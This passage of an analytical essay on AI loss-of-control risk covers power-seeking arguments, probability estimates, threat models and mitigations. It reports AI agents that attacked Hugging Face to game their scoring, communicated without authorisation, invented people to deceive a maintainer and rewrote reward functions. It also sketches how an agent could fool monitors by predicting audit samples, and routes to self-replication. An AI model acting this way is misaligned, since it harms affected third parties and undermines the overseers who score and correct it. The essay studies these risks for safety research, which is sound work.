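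OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. If so, a repeat would be unlikely, but Kapoor and Narayanan point to further cases that emerged in the following weeks. Agents in other OpenAI evaluations had communicated through an old wiki, and some had attacked a software repository. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on.

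If such incidents recur, someone will have to be held responsible. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is usually a crime only if a person does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

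## Do general arguments or specific scenarios make the stronger case?

In the 2026 incidents, investigators found no agent with an aim that outlasted its task. The claim that future AI systems will have such aims, and will take power from people to achieve them, therefore still depends partly on argument.

General arguments describe what almost any capable AI system would have reason to do, without specifying the system or its methods. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* specify both. The general arguments make the better case that the danger deserves attention, because they don't depend on any one story being right. They are much worse at showing how likely the danger is or what would stop it, because both depend on details that only a scenario supplies.

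### Different goals, same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain "drives" unless their designers took care to prevent it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard form of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means would serve almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five examples: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell illustrates the first with the task of fetching coffee, which a system can't do if it's dead.

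The thesis alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets out what else the argument needs. High intelligence must be compatible with almost any final goal, so that a very capable system need not care about people. It must be hard for developers to be sure, before they release a system, that they have trained out its unwanted tendencies. The system must also be capable enough for its pursuit of power to be catastrophic.

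### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the idea mathematically. Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, two of its co-authors, also helped write scenarios in Apollo Research's survey.

The paper models the world as a finite set of states and lets an agent move between them. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The power of a state *s* is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

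power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for s itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that people have shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. An agent that can settle in any of *n* states has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra option increases its power, but by less than the one before.

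The main theorems show that if one action leads to all the options another offers, or to an equivalent set, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions. To count reward functions, Turner and colleagues take one and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent will settle in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the ten rewards all differ. The highest reward lands on shutdown in only a tenth of the shuffles, and in the rest the optimal policy avoids shutdown. For the same reason, most reward functions favour staying alive in Pac-Man, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

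Seeking power is not by definition optimal for most goals, because it can be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and an agent that already behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they offer only a conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, although Turner and colleagues point out that even a careful developer may struggle to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

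### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise, that a wide range of AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

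The theorems don't establish that premise. "Power" in them means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that to save the whales.

Thorstad also imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the theorem's logic, most reward functions favour entering it. If AI systems behaved like that, developers could make most of them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. An intelligent agent would more likely see all those states as much the same. But then the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown also depended on counting states.

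Thorstad's last objection is that the values an agent might have had don't tell us how it will behave. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled versions of his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

This works for Thorstad because his upbringing succeeded. The dispute is over whether training will succeed as well with a very capable AI. Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. But a system can recognise what people would object to and still do it. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face might be wrong, and most of those active at the time still joined in. *The Alignment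 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a system could learn to seek power discreetly if it is punished whenever people notice it seeking power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In any single choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow does find biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and keeping later choices open, but none towards gathering resources or self-improvement. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

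Even the bias towards preserving one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because giving up a goal doesn't in itself mean failing at a goal the agent still has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

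Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats power as having a larger set of possible futures to choose from, and proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer power when one set clearly outranks another. Often neither set does. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might be able either to rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

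| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

Neither choice gives more power in a sense both agents would care about, so someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't predict which one it will choose.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every goal-driven agent of the kind Tarsney models would find that attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. The thesis predicts little about what an agent will do when it has many rivals and seeking power is risky. The general argument is therefore strong in a world like the end of *AI 2027* and much weaker in one like Barak's hot mess. We need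 some of the specific detail that the general argument was meant to avoid to judge which world we are heading for.

One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to defer to anyone with a strong preference, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

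### Six premises and a number

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the general argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

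| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
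| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the product of their probabilities ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reported reaching 3% without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, then revised it to about 4%. Their agreement is only modest support because both worry about the same problem. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses these questions with are already concerned.

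The probabilities of the individual premises are more useful than their product. The AI agents of 2026 make the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, but setting both to 100% would only raise the product to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can prevent unintended power-seeking and whether people would stop it in time.

Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, and people to respond to them as they did to nuclear accidents, which led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. The response could fail if AI improves very quickly, if safe systems cost more than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until they no longer need to. The takeover stories are attempts to show how the response could fail. Of the twelve scenarios for which Stix and colleagues estimated a dollar cost, ten exceed Carlsmith's threshold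 of $1 trillion, but they classed only four as permanent. The step from a trillion-dollar disaster to permanent disempowerment is one of two in Carlsmith's argument to which he gives only a 40% chance.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Supporters of the general argument often explain its lack of detail with a chess analogy that Eliezer Yudkowsky has used for many years. An amateur facing a world champion can predict who will win but not the champion's moves, because anyone who could predict those would play just as well. Similarly, they argue, people shouldn't expect to know how a much more capable AI would defeat them.

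Chess ratings express this kind of prediction as a formula. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't mention a single move.

We can predict that the stronger chess player will win because both players have already played many rated games. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces. An escaped AI would start without computer chips or money, and a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one. Carlsmith finds a similar weakness in the argument that AI could dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled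 what happens to mice.

The analogy does show that a missing detail isn't always a weakness. A scenario can leave out how an AI finds a software vulnerability, since that is what the AI is good at, but it should explain where the AI gets its chips, because no amount of skill lets it run without them.

### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average, although two events can't both be more likely to happen than one of them alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it gave the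 two countries a reason to suspend relations.

Takeover stories carry the same risk. A story with a stolen model, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote may convince a reader who doubts that AI will escape human control, even though every detail makes that exact story less likely. Suppose a scenario has eight necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The whole sequence then has only a 17% chance of happening (0.8⁸).

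Some details of a scenario don't affect its outcome. *AI 2027*, for example, would not become false if the vote it describes came out 7–3 instead. A fair assessment multiplies only the probabilities of the steps the outcome depends on.

Multiplying probabilities can also make the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%, while three give 73%. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true.

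### Many routes with a common cause

Loss of control could happen by many routes, so the total risk can be worrying even if each route is unlikely. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 3% chance (an invented figure) of leading to loss of control. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

The five routes to loss of control probably aren't independent. An AI that hides its aims well enough to sabotage safety research could probably also hide a rogue deployment, and good monitoring could stop both. Suppose all five routes require a misaligned AI that can deceive its developers, and there is a 10% chance that one exists. If it does, each route has an independent 30% chance of succeeding. Each route then has a 3% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8% (0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵)), compared with about 14% if the routes were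 fully independent. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 3%.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on the steps of a single story. If someone estimates the probability of each of eight steps at 80% without considering the others, the whole story could be as likely as 80%, because an AI capable of the first step may be capable of all eight. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises.

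Ruling out one of the five independent routes lowers the total from 14% to 11%. Showing that a grid-control AI couldn't have throttled battery factories would not weaken the scenario in *AI 2027*. Evidence against a shared cause lowers the total more. If developers could reliably detect deception, all five routes in the second example would become less likely.

A general claim becomes less credible if experts keep failing to write a specific scenario that supports it. Suppose someone gives loss of control a 10% chance. They also think experts have a 90% chance of writing at least one scenario that stands up to scrutiny if the danger is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If no scenario stands up, their estimate should drop to under 2%.

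The chess analogy weakens this test. If an AI would win by moves that people can't foresee, experts might have only a 50% chance of writing a good scenario even if the danger is real. Their failure to write one would then lower the estimate only to about 7%. Relying heavily on the analogy makes the argument harder to refute this way, but it also gives other people less reason to accept it.

So far, no published scenario is convincing at every step, but many steps are no longer speculative. If several more years of work produce no plausible account of how an AI could stay out of human control, that should somewhat reduce confidence in the general argument.

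### The evidence for each

Scenarios are easier to test because they are more specific. Researchers can find out whether a model can copy itself, how quickly a cloud company would notice, or how many suitable computers are badly secured. The general argument depends more on how training shapes a system's aims. It would gain support if unrelated models kept seeking the same resources for purposes that outlasted their tasks. It would lose support if models became much better at long projects and their misbehaviour stayed tied to the task, as Barak expects.

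*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review so far. It covers eight properties that researchers consider relevant to loss of control, and both general arguments and specific scenarios rely on these properties. The review examined 19 studies, some of which covered several properties, for a total of 25 assessments. It appeared in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025 and the models it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier.

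Three authors rated each assessment on whether the test measures the right thing, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to the real world. A single "insufficient" rating made an assessment "speculative". Mostly cautious ratings made it "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study's findings counted against the property. Mostly good ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible. The last two columns of the table show how the verdicts might change with stricter or more lenient scoring.

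| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a model) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
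| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They didn't combine the properties into an overall score because nobody has a tested model of how those properties work together. They also left out passive loss of control.

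Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours alarming results because striking findings attract more attention than null results. Uuk and Koivula also work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause on giant AI experiments. A verdict no stronger than "weakly plausible" is more credible from a group with those leanings.

What the verdict means for the general argument is less clear. Uuk and colleagues write that weak evidence from current models doesn't disconfirm the argument, because dangerous tendencies may appear only in more capable systems. That is possible, but if weak results never count against the argument, strong ones shouldn't count for it either. The fairer conclusion is that mid-2025 models were a poor test of the argument.

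### Ratings that later results would test

Replication is the most obvious candidate for a new rating. The review called it speculative because its two studies conflicted. Pan and colleagues had shown a model copying itself, while AISI's RepliBench suggested that models still lacked some of the necessary skills. Palisade's tests in May 2026 combined a break-in with self-copying, which neither study had done. If Palisade's tests received the same cautious ratings as Pan's study, there would be two studies in favour and one against, and the verdict would probably become "weakly plausible". Palisade's use of prepared targets would still count against a higher rating.

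The main uncertainty about reward hacking was whether it would appear without artificial encouragement. In one study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. The July 2026 attack is direct evidence on this question, because nobody had designed the test to provoke agents into trying to game the scoring.

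Most of the deception studies had prompted or strongly guided their models, so AISI's case of an agent inventing people to fool a software maintainer is also relevant. Such incidents are more realistic than laboratory tests but harder to interpret. Under the review's scheme, they might do well on whether the result carries over to the real world but badly on whether it shows the property in question.

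The rating for situational awareness is the only one that could move either up or down depending on how strictly people score the studies, partly because a model may recognise a test simply from having seen it in training. The AISI incident doesn't settle which way the rating should move, because AISI couldn't tell when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Self-preservation is the first item on Bostrom's list, but the later incidents add less evidence for it than for any other item. One of the two studies in the review put 16 models in staged crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. It is hard to tell from such a set-up whether a model was trying to survive or trying to solve the problem. OpenAI's agents had days to prepare for the end of their test but made no effort to keep running after it.

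## How would concrete threat models change what researchers work on?

A researcher who expects an AI to escape onto the internet has reason to study different things from one who expects people to hand over control gradually. Researchers disagree about how much such expectations should influence what they study.

Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, held an online *AMA* ("ask me anything") in spring 2021. One participant remarked that people had written surprisingly little about concrete threat models, and asked whether any neglected ones would lead to very different priorities in alignment research. Christiano had no good answer. He thought of a threat model as something everyone can make for themselves, a model of the whole "space of threats" rather than a short list of things somebody might discover.

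Another participant used the term more narrowly, as people do in computer security, where a team picks one set of assumptions about the attackers and plans around it. For example, the team might assume that the attackers know one or two secret software flaws and have a helper inside the company who lacks administrator rights. There are far too many threat models of this kind to list, but a team can still choose one and work on it.

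Sorting threats in two ways shows why Christiano preferred a model of the whole space. The harm can originate with people or with AI, and one actor or many can be responsible. A state's cyber weapon has one human actor behind it, a race between companies has several, and *AI 2027* has a single misaligned AI. The fourth combination, many AI agents with nobody in charge, is easy to leave out of a list of famous scenarios, but it describes the attack on Hugging Face quite well.

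Christiano also guessed that detailed stories are rare because they take a long time to write and are almost certainly wrong, and because it is demoralising when a reader with the right background spots the mistakes. He added that it is unclear what anyone would do with a finished story, since most researchers already have a specific plan that excites them more.

The last point surprised the questioner, who had assumed that researchers choose their work to fit a threat model. On that assumption, someone worried about a world run by incomprehensible AI systems would want different research from someone worried about one agent with a subtly wrong objective. Christiano replied that most researchers have expectations about narrower questions, such as how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences, how those preferences will relate to training, and how well people will understand the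 systems. A threat model combines many such guesses.

There is some support for the idea that concrete threat models would change what researchers work on. Rohin Shah wanted to judge research by how much it reduces the likelihood of a particular threat scenario, and *Threat Model Literature Review* assesses published threat models by how well they help researchers find and choose alignment projects. Even a flawed scenario can guide work on technology that doesn't fully exist yet. But a researcher who commits to the wrong scenario may waste years, and some projects are worthwhile under almost any scenario.

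Christiano seems to be right about alignment research, the subject of the question. Agent-4, Sable and the model in Evan Hubinger's sabotage scenario differ in many ways, but a training method that reliably gave models the intended aims would stop all three. The questioner's view is more convincing for AI safety as a whole, because some scenarios barely depend on the AI's aims.

Christiano named one kind of threat that lacked a good write-up. People are fragile, so even a weak AI might take over while the world is falling apart for other reasons. Preventing this would require sturdier hospitals, supply chains and governments at least as much as better-aligned models.

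### Five scenarios and six lines of research

The table gives rough judgements of how much each line of research would help against five scenarios. Interpretability means working out what a model is doing from its internal activity or its written reasoning. Institutional safeguards include laws, outside oversight and keeping people trained to do important jobs without AI.

| Scenario | Alignment training | Interpretability | Capability tests | Computer security | Incident investigation | Institutional safeguards |
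|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet escape | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Rogue deployment | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Sabotage of AI research | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Runaway cyber weapon | Little | Little | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Gradual handover | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong |

An escape requires several abilities that researchers can test separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown makes the assessment of loss-of-control risk more concrete. Palisade tested one of these precursors, self-replication. Computer security matters whatever the AI's goals, because each secured machine is one fewer place for a copy to run.

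A rogue deployment runs on the company's own computers, so its security staff are in the best position to prevent one. The METR researcher who played a malicious Claude found weaknesses that Anthropic could then start fixing. The June alarm at OpenAI supports the case for investigating incidents, because a fuller inquiry might have persuaded staff to stop the run before the attack on Hugging Face.

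Alignment training is central because monitoring offers little protection against deliberately poor research, so much depends on whether the model is inclined to produce it. Unlike the self-tests in Hubinger's scenario, interpretability could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own reports. Casper and Mindermann ask for ways to verify the AI systems that supervise other AI, and to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable. Investigation also matters because staff have to tell sabotage from honest mistakes before they can undo the harm.

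Alignment training does little to protect against a cyber weapon that works as its makers intended. Computer security helps more, because measures such as offline backups work no matter who built the weapon. Casper and Mindermann want faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure and AI tools that favour defenders. Tests could show what such a weapon might do, but not whether anyone would release it, and release was the factor that mattered most in GovAI's quantified model of computer worms.

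Research programmes often separate misuse from misalignment, so they could overlook a weapon that a state releases on purpose and then can't recall, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. Richard Ngo rejects the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*.

In a gradual handover, no AI has to break any rule, so security staff may have nothing to detect. The tax authority's best protection would be to keep enough trained officials to take back its work from AI. Casper and Mindermann see value in studying how AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and in discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions.

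Computer security is strongly linked to three of the five scenarios and helps somewhat with a fourth. Institutional safeguards help at least somewhat with all five, and incident investigation with four.

But the best use of money also depends on which scenario is most likely. Suppose a strong link counts for 2 points, some help for 1 and little help for 0. If all five scenarios get equal weight, computer security comes first with an average of 1.4, and alignment training gets 1.0. If sabotage gets half the weight and the others an eighth each, incident investigation leads with 1.5, alignment training rises to about 1.4, and computer security falls to 1.25. These weights are invented, but much of the dispute between security specialists and alignment researchers over the 2026 incidents is about how likely each scenario is.

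### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Casper and Mindermann were two of the lead writers of the consensus, which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The consensus describes assessing loss-of-control risk as still much more prediction than empirical science.

Its first request is for better measurement. Researchers should test for abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They should also study how often AI systems use these abilities and why, and define clear red lines. Results depend on the model, the surrounding software, the task and the budget, so a claim that "AI can replicate itself" means little without those details. Casper and Mindermann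 stress that experiments so far have tested individual abilities and don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

They also want secure access for independent evaluators, measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Outside authorities should know when a company is internally using a model that crosses a regulatory threshold.

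People may deliberately release agents that pursue goals on their own, which differs from the usual story of an AI escaping. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. Casper and Mindermann report credible fears that such agents could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and call preparing guardrails and security measures a pressing priority.

The contributors wanted researchers to test several agents working together and to monitor groups of agents in use. Both requests look well judged after the attack on Hugging Face two months later. The consensus lists the testing under the use of agents in the economy and the monitoring under cyber misuse, but both also belong under loss of control, because OpenAI's agents coordinated without anyone misusing them.

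The 2026 edition treats society's resilience as a main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. This kind of work is needed to address Christiano's fragile-world threat, although Casper and Mindermann justify it by the growing number of incidents. They give much less attention to gradual handover, partly because they limit the consensus to technical research and exclude AI policy research. That is a serious gap if institutional safeguards are the main protection against gradual handover. They do acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

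### Hazard analysis with STPA

Most of the scenarios described so far began with a writer imagining how events might unfold. Engineers in safety-critical industries often use more systematic methods, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

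STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to those losses).
2. Draw the control loop, showing who controls the system, how they act on it and how they learn what it is doing.
3. For each control action, consider four ways it could be unsafe. People may fail to take it when they should, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
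4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

In the worked example, an intelligence agency obtains legal access to the chats of suspected terrorists and has an AI agent read them. The agent flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and human officers follow up. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb plot that nobody has identified.

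The controllers, who oversee the agent, check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with plots they hear about from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, or add another check before officers act.

The third step produces a list of four unsafe actions the overseers could take: leaving a failing agent in service, updating one that was working well, withdrawing a failing one too late, or putting it back into service too soon.

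The fourth step, for example, is to explain why the overseers would leave a failing agent in service. They might do so because the agent can predict which conversations they will sample and follows its instructions only for those. Suppose it fails to flag five real plots, and the overseers check a random 2% of unflagged conversations. They have about a 10% chance of finding at least one plot (1 − 0.98⁵). If the agent can predict the sample, that chance falls to zero and its record looks perfect. The agency could respond by drawing the sample only after the agent has made its decisions and hiding the sampling method from it.

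Other explanations involve no deception. The agent may discover patterns that predict a bombing better than the overseers' chosen terms. When the overseers notice that it is ignoring some of those terms, they force it to use them, which makes it worse at finding plots. Or its earlier training may have taught it to value privacy so highly that it won't flag a conversation if that would identify the participants. The agency's approval process could also be so slow that the plotters have changed their code words by the time an update arrives.

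These explanations call for different work: alignment training for the privacy problem, changes to the agency's procedures for the slow approvals, and better monitoring for the predictable samples. A writer looking for a dramatic scenario might have considered only the deceptive agent and overlooked some of this work.

Barrett and colleagues use "loss of control" here to mean any failure to keep a system that contains AI within its safe limits. The agency could still switch its agent off, so most of these cases would not count as loss of control under the official definitions. But the cases show how people could come to trust an agent that is no longer trustworthy.

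Barrett and colleagues studied only one simple control loop and did not compare STPA with other methods. They know of no technique certain to find every hazard. They also left out interactions among several AI agents and systems that improve themselves, so their analysis wouldn't cover 1,200 agents on a message board or an Agent-4 that designs its successor.

It is also unclear whether STPA could be applied to a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues argue that even a failed attempt would be useful, because designers who can't draw a workable control structure would learn that they shouldn't build the system. This depends on the designers being honest with themselves, since drawing a box labelled "human controller" is much easier than showing that a person could do the job.

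### Limiting what an AI can reach

STPA requires analysts to think of reasons an AI might misbehave. Stix and colleagues propose a way to reduce the danger without knowing those reasons. They found no agreement on which abilities and tendencies would let an AI cause a loss of control, how these combine, or at what level they become dangerous. But whoever deploys an AI already decides where it works and what it can access.

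Their framework has three parts. The *deployment context* is the AI's setting and task. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities available to the AI, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are what it may do with them. For example, an AI might have access to a social media site but only be allowed to read posts.

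Stix and colleagues recommend extra care where failures could be severe and spread quickly, as in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Everywhere else, an AI should have only the access its task requires, an old security principle called least privilege.

The paper illustrates the method with an assistant that reads and answers email. Its proposed affordances are the mail system, the internet, and the user's calendar and files. It doesn't need the internet to answer messages, so the user can remove that access. It also doesn't need permission to delete messages, because it can archive them. The user can then narrow the remaining access by sharing only one folder of files, hiding the details of appointments, and approving each message before the assistant sends it. The user should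 review the list again after switching to a more capable model.

It is harder to choose restrictions for a complicated job. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting from the mistakes a model makes on realistic test questions:

permissions to restrict = those a wrong answer needs − those the right answer needs

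Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an analyst with "secret" clearance who asks an AI assistant to summarise notes from a "top secret" briefing, in which some lines have no classification marking. The assistant should leave those lines out, suggest markings and ask a human specialist to confirm them. It would be wrong to treat the lines as unclassified, which could leak secrets, or to mark them all "top secret" without telling anyone. The researchers would therefore stop the assistant from adding markings directly to the notes and from summarising unmarked lines, which would still let it respond correctly.

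An agency can do this now with evidence it collects itself. But the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are mistakes its author has already thought of. Removing permissions also fails when harmful and useful work require the same ones. An agent that writes deliberately poor research code needs the same access as one that writes good code, so there is no extra access to remove. Limits on access are therefore more useful against escapes and rogue deployments than against sabotage.

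Stix and colleagues expect such limits to weaken over time. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so competition will push companies and governments to relax them. A much more capable AI might also persuade people to give it more access. The result would be a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that misalignment or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe every deployment after that point as "a roll of the dice", and think most scenarios after it eventually lead to loss of control.

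Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect vulnerability, but whether disaster follows depends on how quickly protection improves. If the chance of a loss of control stayed at 1% a year, the total over a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If better safeguards instead halved that annual chance every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

Their framework still relies on threat models. Under its checklist, whoever deploys the AI should provide an in-depth threat model of all plausible failures, because an organisation can't judge what access is dangerous without some idea of what could go wrong.

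### The costs of being concrete

A detailed threat model can focus too narrowly on preventing a repeat of the last incident. For example, a threat model that mentions only message boards would miss the old wiki that some of OpenAI's other agents used. One that covers every place where agents can leave text for each other would include both. STPA helps avoid this narrowness because it starts from the control loop, so analysts can consider failures that have never happened.

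Casper and Mindermann describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a serious risk. Engineers in nuclear safety and aviation routinely analyse accidents that haven't happened yet, but this is still uncommon in AI.

Concrete scenarios also make good tests, but models can learn to recognise them. When Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so Apollo concluded that the results weren't reliable evidence of alignment. This problem adds to the weaknesses Uuk and colleagues found in the existing evidence. It also affects Pistillo and colleagues' method, because a model that recognises a benchmark may give the right answers and so give researchers no mistakes to learn from.

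Casper and Mindermann suggest removing clues that let a model recognise a test, watching for suspicious behaviour during the test, and designing controls that future systems would find hard to evade. Limits on access work even if a model passed its tests dishonestly. Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face largely because they knew they were being scored.

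A third drawback is that researchers may neglect threats that are hard to present as a story. If they choose their projects from the twelve scenarios in Stix and colleagues' survey, their research will leave out disempowerment, which the survey's method did not capture.

Slow changes can still be studied concretely. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, which found a sharp rise in discussion of emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. Researchers could similarly track how many officials in a tax authority can still do an assessment without AI. Unforeseen routes to loss of control are harder to prepare for, so it may be best to spend part of the budget on measures that don't depend on a particular route, such as offline backups and tested manual procedures.

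A detailed scenario may also help an attacker. A hazard analysis of a real intelligence agency, for example, would list the agency's weaknesses. The Toronto team restricted access to the code of its adaptive worm for a similar reason.

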